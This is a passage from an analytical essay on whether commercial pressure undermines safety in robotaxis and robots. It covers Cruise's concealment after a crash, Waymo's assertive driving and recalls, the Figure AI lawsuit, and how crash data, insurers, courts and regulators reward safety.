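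The evidence about what Cruise told people afterwards is stronger. The boards of Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 it reported that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In several of the meetings Cruise tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end, and no one from Cruise told them what it showed. Cruise also told journalists about the hit-and-run driver but left out the dragging.

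The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They thought Cruise had been preoccupied with correcting claims that its car had caused the accident, and they did not find that its leaders had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' more generous account, and it deserves more weight than a report the two companies paid for.

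California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

When General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a year later, it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and the growing competition. Cruise had lost its most important market and many months of driving because of the crash, so the crash probably contributed to the decision, but General Motors might have left anyway. It's also unclear how much of the damage came from the crash and how much from the concealment. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it would still have had a serious defect to fix, but it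 would have been in a much better position to ask for its permits back.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

For years, Waymo's cars drove so cautiously that they could be a nuisance. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) interviewed a regular passenger in San Francisco who had avoided taking them downtown. One Waymo had once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

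The cars had changed by the end of 2025, when the same passenger was taking them downtown and thought they handled traffic as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes came closer to other cars than a person would. A pedestrian described a Waymo that started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

Waymo made the change deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco" because the city gets so busy. Managers rarely say on the record that a car's driving style had to change so that the business could grow.

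Ludwick also argued that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said traffic rules can conflict, since a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct the road. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will therefore go around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This is a serious argument, close to Edwin Olson's case against excessive caution. But crossing a double yellow line puts the car in the path of oncoming traffic, so the manoeuvre's safety depends on how well the software judges the gap.

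Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the change made its cars more dangerous. Bindley's examples are anecdotes, and Waymo has not published crash rates for the same streets before and after the change. In December 2025 Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and by the following autumn it reported 95% fewer, so there is no sign of harm in the totals. But those figures cover all its driving since the service began, so a change in one kind of situation might not show up in them.

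### Five recalls in a year

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five safety recalls, which were formal notices to NHTSA about changes to software or operating limits. Waymo owns all the cars, so no customer had to return one.

| Date filed | What the cars did | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove past it | 3,067 |
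| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 |
| 2 July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 |
| 19 November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | 4,488 |

The first three counts come from the federal filings. The last two come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, in which Rivers (2026) cites the recall documents and takes both recalls to cover the entire driverless fleet. News reports sometimes give other figures. All of these figures include every car that had the affected system, though only a small fraction of those cars did anything wrong.

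No source so far shows that the assertive tuning caused any of the incidents behind these recalls. The school-bus recall is the closest case, because it involved a feature meant to keep traffic moving.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after media reports about an incident in Georgia.

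Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive past the flashing lights to clear the road.

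The courtesy feature had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour, and better prediction normally makes a car safer, so neither was obviously reckless. The failure came from combining them in software that put not obstructing a bus ahead of the rule about staying still for one. According to the filing, the fix reversed that priority.

The August release came out at about the time people in San Francisco were noticing more assertive driving. The release may have made the cars more assertive, but the timing is only weak evidence of that, and Waymo does not mention assertiveness in its filing.

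Waymo acted fairly quickly once it found the fault. The first known event was on 22 September, engineers traced the cause in October, and the corrected software reached every car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On 2 December, its safety board decided on a recall after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo said its cars now did better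 than human drivers around school buses.

CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that Waymo refused the district's request and did not explain why. Of the decisions in Waymo's record, this one looks most like choosing service over extra caution. A pause for a few hours a day would have reduced Waymo's coverage somewhat at busy times, while the remaining risk fell on children who were not its customers. But if Waymo was right about its software, human drivers, who illegally pass school buses more often, could have replaced some of its cars during a pause.

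An incident on 12 January 2026 shows that the software was only part of the problem. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

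The car's fallback had worked as intended until the remote worker gave the wrong answer. Waymo could prevent this error by not letting remote workers overrule the software when it detects signs of an active school bus. But then a false alarm, such as mistaking a parked bus for an active one, could leave the car stuck in the road until the bus moved.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA returned to the issue in November 2026, opening a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, dates the query to 6 November and adds that Waymo has reported no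 citations since March.

A query is not a finding, and "most" is hard to interpret without more data. The faulty software was on the road for about two months before the fix. Nearly a year has passed since then, and Waymo's service has grown. If, to use invented figures, there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly number would have fallen by three-quarters. The later incidents may also have different causes, as the one on 12 January did. Even so, if the fix had fully solved the problem, most of the incidents would not have come after it.

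### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described the defect: on faster roads, its cars tended to slow down but not stop when a lane might be impassable.

The car had to make the same kind of choice as with the empty bag. Most water on a road is harmless, and stopping for every large puddle on a fast road risks a rear-end crash. That may be why the software treated faster roads this way, but this is a guess, because Waymo's filing doesn't give a reason.

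Waymo first responded by limiting its service. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. As a result, some people couldn't get a ride in heavy rain. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

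In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons. The cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, or they had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second reason is a conflict between two safety rules, since a car that puts too much weight on avoiding a nearby truck might cross a line of cones to do it. A developer can therefore get priorities wrong without trading safety for speed or revenue.

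Twelve of the 13 incursions happened on two days. Every Waymo car has much the same software, so a cone layout that confuses one car can confuse several in a row, whereas a human driver may well correctly read a layout that the previous driver misread. Errors by a fleet are therefore more dangerous than the same number of errors by unconnected drivers, especially for a road crew that has just had one near miss.

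Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June, after a pause of about five weeks. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight than other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV cited two events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

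On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order covers Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its commercial one. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless service there, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The DMV has not set a date for service to resume.

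The ban became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also taken its cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's regulator has no authority. Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that no one was hurt on Route 101.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished correcting that fault on 6 November.

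Waymo's conduct on freeways is mixed evidence about its priorities. In April and May it restricted a valuable service on its own initiative, before anyone had been hurt. In the autumn, its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the incursion on Route 101, and a regulator, rather than Waymo, ended driverless freeway service in California. The public record doesn't show what Waymo's managers knew between 1 October and 9 November, or which restrictions they tried first.

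### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The same conflict can arise for robots that work near people. Figure AI, a Californian company, develops humanoid robots for factories and homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in federal court in November 2025. CNBC reported that Gruendel accused Figure of firing him in September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints.

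According to Gruendel's complaint against Figure, he had warned executives that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He said that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. He also alleged that Figure had shown investors a safety plan and then gutted it after they invested. Figure said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

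Gruendel's complaint against Figure is the weakest evidence of the four cases, because it gives only one side's account and he has a financial interest in winning. It is also the only case in which a person responsible for safety describes the pressure from inside the company. If the allegation about investors is true, they cared about safety and Figure had an incentive to promise it, but nothing made the company keep that promise after the funding round closed. Philip Koopman has warned of much the same problem in companies that put survival ahead of safety.

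### Learning from failures

Journalists and investigators wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers make 1,000 software changes to improve service and 1,000 for other reasons, and that ten of each lead to a recall. The two kinds of change are equally risky, but a person who reads only the 20 recall filings will find a service motive behind half of them and may conclude that service changes are especially dangerous. To see that they aren't, the reader would need to know about the 1,980 changes that didn't lead to a recall, and developers don't publish a list of those.

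The selected examples also underrepresent cases of restraint. When a developer delays a release because a test went badly, there is no crash to investigate and usually no news story. Aurora's decision to put observers back in its trucks became public mainly because the company had already announced that the trucks were driverless.

Failures can establish that something is possible. Uber accepted a slower response to real hazards to limit false alarms, and a Waymo feature for keeping out of a bus's way overrode the rule that protects children getting on and off the bus. One good example is enough to refute the claim that these things never happen, or that a developer with a strong commercial reason to be safe will always avoid them.

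Estimating how often these cases happen would take different data. For Waymo, the most useful figures would be how many stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes its cars have encountered, and how many they handled correctly. Its recall filings include neither figure.

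## Whether customers, insurers, courts and regulators make safety pay

A developer earns more from a safer car only if the people who pay, insure, sue or license it can tell that the car is safer. They can rarely tell this from recall filings alone. Crash records are more useful if the developer also publishes how far its cars drove. Waymo does this for each city, but most of its competitors don't.

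### Waymo's crash record

Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the estimated rate for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes that were someone else's fault and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash in American police records involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles nationally. If an analyst compared a driverless fleet with the national crash rate, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost twice as dangerous.

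The table gives the main results. Waymo calculates its 95% confidence intervals with standard methods for rare events. The intervals here come from applying one of these, the exact Poisson method, to Waymo's counts and treating the human rate as known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
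| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Front-to-rear, any injury | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals account only for chance, and the benchmark could also be wrong. In a blog post on 24 September, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the same calculation gives about 510 crashes avoided. "At least" is therefore too strong, but the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less holds, because the difference would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human injury rate more than fivefold.

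An independent IIHS study examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Injury crashes fell by 81% overall, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

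Neither comparison covers everything. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Waymo also combines the results from all its software versions. It doesn't report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

### Tesla's driverless record

By the end of September 2026, Tesla's cars had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about two million miles) without a human in the car to supervise, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) used federal crash reports to count 24 crashes over that period. Brad Munchen, whose newsletter Motorhead published the count, is a critic of Tesla.

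That is 12 crashes per million miles, but many reports to NHTSA concern trivial contact. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as in the IIHS study, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles. The true figure is probably higher, because in 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents. The human rate of 4.06 falls between 2.6 and 12, so these numbers don't show whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

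Crash rates also depend on location. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet could look three times safer than another just by operating in an easier city. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that Tesla's service was often limited to outlying areas and that customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July 2026, only 380,000 of them without a safety monitor in the car. Most of Tesla's early miles are therefore weak evidence about driverless operation.

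It isn't always clear who was driving. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator had taken over the steering, three of them since the company began removing its monitors in January. Tesla reported all five as crashes with its automated system engaged. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes such a crash.

Tesla's driverless fleet seems to be crashing less often per mile, contrary to the newsletter's argument that Tesla's crashes are growing faster than its mileage. The fleet had nine crashes from May to July, by which time it had driven somewhat over 380,000 miles. In August and September it had 15 crashes and drove about 1.5 million more miles. The rate per mile roughly halved, though with so few crashes this could be luck. The newest vehicles are even harder to judge. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds,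 2026) gives eight crashes in about two months of service, but that count is hard to interpret without the mileage.

Raw crash totals can also mislead in Tesla's favour, because they don't account for how much less it drove than Waymo. In June 2026 Electrek gave totals of 18 reported crashes for Tesla and about 697 for Waymo, which then had some 3,000 cars.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

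In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen develop Koopman's warning that fewer deaths overall can hide more danger to pedestrians. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while robotaxis driving the same distance would kill 30 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%.

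Waymo's record doesn't show this pattern, since injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have all fallen by at least as much as injuries overall. But the published categories don't separately count children or road workers, whom Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone faults endangered.

Koopman and Widen also object to treating careless driving as acceptable because the average is good. Human drivers can't excuse running a red light by pointing to years without a crash. A breach of traffic law affects the crash rate only if it causes injury or damage. If one in 10,000 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, the 12 citations that Waymo knew of when it recalled its software would correspond to about 0.001 expected injuries. A fault like this can persist for years without changing the average, and it may not appear in the crash data until a child is injured.

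### Customers

People tell researchers that they want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, some for self-driving cars and others for cars with human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

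Waymo's injury crash rate is 5.6 times lower than the estimated rate for human drivers, so it would roughly meet the first standard but fall far short of the second. The comparison is loose because the survey didn't cover injury crash rates.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) offers a reason why people demand such high levels of safety from self-driving cars. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is 20% safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

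Fares are a better test than surveys of what safety is worth to passengers, because passengers have to pay them. Many customers were evidently willing to pay more for a Waymo. In spring 2025, Obi, a company that compares ride prices, found that an average ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 with Waymo, $15.58 with Uber and $14.44 with Lyft. In later prices that Axios published, Waymo's premium over Uber had fallen from 31% to 13%, or $2.22 a ride.

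Safety probably explains only part of the premium. By NHTSA's broadest estimate, crashes cost 41 cents a mile, or $2.05 for a five-mile ride. Cutting that by 82% would be worth $1.68, and much of the benefit would go to people outside the car. Passengers may also be paying for privacy, a smoother ride or the novelty, and they don't have to tip. Tesla has no permit for paid driverless rides in California and has to put a person at the wheel, so its much lower average of $8.17 doesn't show that passengers want a discount for riding in a less safe driverless car.

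Demand for Waymo's rides also appears to have stayed strong after its recalls. The company's driverless rides in California reached a record in September 2026, after three of the five recalls. The service area was growing, so ridership might have risen more without the recalls. But passengers who care only about their own safety have little reason to react to a fault that mainly endangers children near a bus.

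Customers can respond only to what they hear about. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that on an earnings call in July, Tesla's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in the company's unsupervised miles. Tesla had reported three driverless crashes to NHTSA for each month from May to July. They may all have been minor, but the federal reports have no "notable" category, so the claim is hard to check.

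Serious crashes can also escape attention. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the federal data for July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had not connected any of them to FSD or to Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. The cars were supervised, so the figures don't cover the robotaxis, but they show that a death can occur without affecting a product's reputation. Crashes affect sales when they become news, so a developer can protect sales by preventing crashes or by keeping them quiet.

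### Insurers

An insurer has a more direct interest in the crash rate, because it pays the claims. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, in which other people seek compensation from the car's operator. The first covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that property damage claims were 76% lower than for human drivers and that there were no claims for bodily injury.

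The second study covered about 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo had only two injury claims, against about 26 expected, so the 95% interval for that reduction is wide, from 72% to 99%. The study also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars can't explain much of Waymo's advantage.

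Claims data don't depend on crashes being reported to the police, but they reflect legal responsibility as well as danger. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in those crashes the driver behind is usually liable. If a false alarm makes a robotaxi stop needlessly and someone hits it from behind, the other driver's insurer will probably pay. Insurance therefore gives a robotaxi company little reason to reduce false alarms, even when they injure people.

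The savings are also small. At Brad Templeton's figure of 6 cents a mile, a 90% reduction would save $2,700 a year on a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year. That is about 3% of the robotaxi's revenue if half of those miles carry passengers at $3.20 a mile.

Insurers have been slow to price automated miles differently. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported in July that NAMIC, a trade association of American mutual insurers, first wanted credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes and the cost of repairs. Repair costs matter because even a slight impact can damage an expensive sensor. If a car has half as many crashes but each costs twice as much to repair, its owner saves nothing on the part of the premium that covers repairs.

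In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that cut the price per mile by about half while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was driving. The discount rewards owners for using the software, and it gives Tesla a selling point if the software keeps claims low.

However, a low claim rate for FSD miles might partly reflect where people use FSD. City driving made up 42% of the miles in Tesla's October safety report, up from 36% a year earlier, and highway driving has fewer crashes per mile. An insurer would need to compare the same drivers on the same kinds of road. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Markey (2026) also complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's own figures.

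For its planned launches in London and Munich, Waymo has made an agreement with the insurer Allianz Partners that covers insurance, claims and safety research. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer compensate the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove a software defect, and an experienced insurer has a reason to look for one.

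### Courts

In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), the law professor Gary Marchant and the computer scientist Rida Bazzi predicted that juries would be harsh on autonomous vehicles even if the vehicles were safer than human drivers. Jurors hear about the person who was injured but not about the people the technology saved, because no one knows who they are. A machine may also make a mistake that almost any human would have avoided, which makes the crash seem inexcusable even if such crashes are rare.

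In an experiment that W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors punished companies more severely if they had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A developer that fears this reaction may avoid writing such an analysis, even though it could help the developer decide which improvement to make first.

The best-known test so far is the case of Naibel Benavides Leon. In 2019, a Tesla owner using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the damages at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total came to about $243 million.

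Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had kept his foot on the accelerator and overridden the car's speed control. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The punitive damages were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, as Marchant and Bazzi would have expected. But the case is an imperfect test of their prediction, because it concerned driver assistance and the jury gave the human driver two-thirds of the blame. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads for which it was not designed. Other juries have sided with Tesla, which won two California trials in 2023 over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot.

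Even a verdict of this size has a limited effect on a large company. It equals about 31% of the $787 million net profit that 苏 reports for Tesla's third quarter of 2026, or $140 for each of Tesla's 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla could afford one such verdict, but not one a month. The same award would bankrupt most start-ups.

Courts can penalize a developer only for what a plaintiff can prove. In the Benavides case, an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it couldn't find. The data helped to show what the car had detected before the impact, and without them the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case for the same crash. A developer can also settle a claim confidentially, as Tesla did with two other Autopilot cases soon after the verdict, which limits what later victims and customers can learn.

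Widen and Koopman have proposed a simpler test for driverless cars. A court would treat the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a human, and make the manufacturer pay when the computer breaches that duty. A victim could then show that the car ran a red light without having to find the fault in a neural network. The manufacturer would have to pay for careless acts that injure someone, however safe its cars are on average, but not for the many that happen to hurt nobody.

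### Regulators

Traffic police can penalise a dangerous act before it causes harm, but California's law was long based on the assumption that a car had a driver they could ticket. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they couldn't issue a ticket. Since July 2026, police have been able to give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which goes to the DMV.

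The notice matters because the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, a power it used against Cruise in 2023 and in Waymo's freeway ban. The notice carries no fine, and a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to Alphabet. But under these rules, ordinary traffic offences can put at risk the permit, which a robotaxi company needs above all.

The notices still depend on an officer seeing the offence. School districts have cameras on their buses, and highway patrol officers are often present at closed lanes, so a developer will hear about mistakes there. A developer that fixes faults in the order officials complain about them may neglect equally dangerous behaviour on a quiet street at night.

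Federal reporting has a similar weakness. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but IIHS points out that they don't have to report their mileage or whether a human was supervising. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise or Zoox. A company with a good record has a reason to publish its mileage. There is little sign that customers suspect companies that don't publish theirs, though in theory they should.

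The public can't see everything that NHTSA receives. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in the federal records limit what people can learn about deaths involving Tesla's driver assistance. Requiring every developer to publish mileage by city, with and without a supervisor, would cost little and would make it much harder to present a fleet as safe when it is only small.

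Congress has debated a general law on driverless cars since 2017. A version of the SELF DRIVE Act that House members introduced in February 2026 proposed that developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to operate. It would also have let each manufacturer put far more vehicles without conventional controls on the road. A safety case can cover rare hazards that haven't yet caused a crash, though its value depends on whether a regulator checks it.

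The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and manufacturers remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates. If a software release made cars in Munich drive past school buses, as one did with Waymo's cars in August 2025, the manufacturer couldn't escape liability by showing that the cars were sound when they left the factory.

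The victim still has to show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. A good average crash rate may not settle that question, and courts will have to decide how much weight to give it. But the directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove one. A developer that loses or withholds crash data is therefore more likely to lose the case, which weakens the incentive to hide incidents.

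### Profits and safety in aviation

Profit can also affect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits, especially the smaller airlines, tended to have more accidents and incidents the following year.

An airline short of money might put off maintenance or training, since the saving is immediate and an accident may never happen. Rose's results are consistent with this, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents. Federal regulators closely supervised airlines throughout the period, so regulation evidently didn't remove the link between low profits and accidents.

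Few robotaxi developers make money from driverless rides, and in this they resemble the smaller airlines. Many depend on a parent company or investors, who can withdraw. Lower profits need not lead to less spending on technology. In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's net profit fell by 43% from a year earlier while its research and development spending rose by 69%. That budget also pays for humanoid robots and chips, and Tesla had $45 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on, a reserve that a start-up about to run out of funding does not have.
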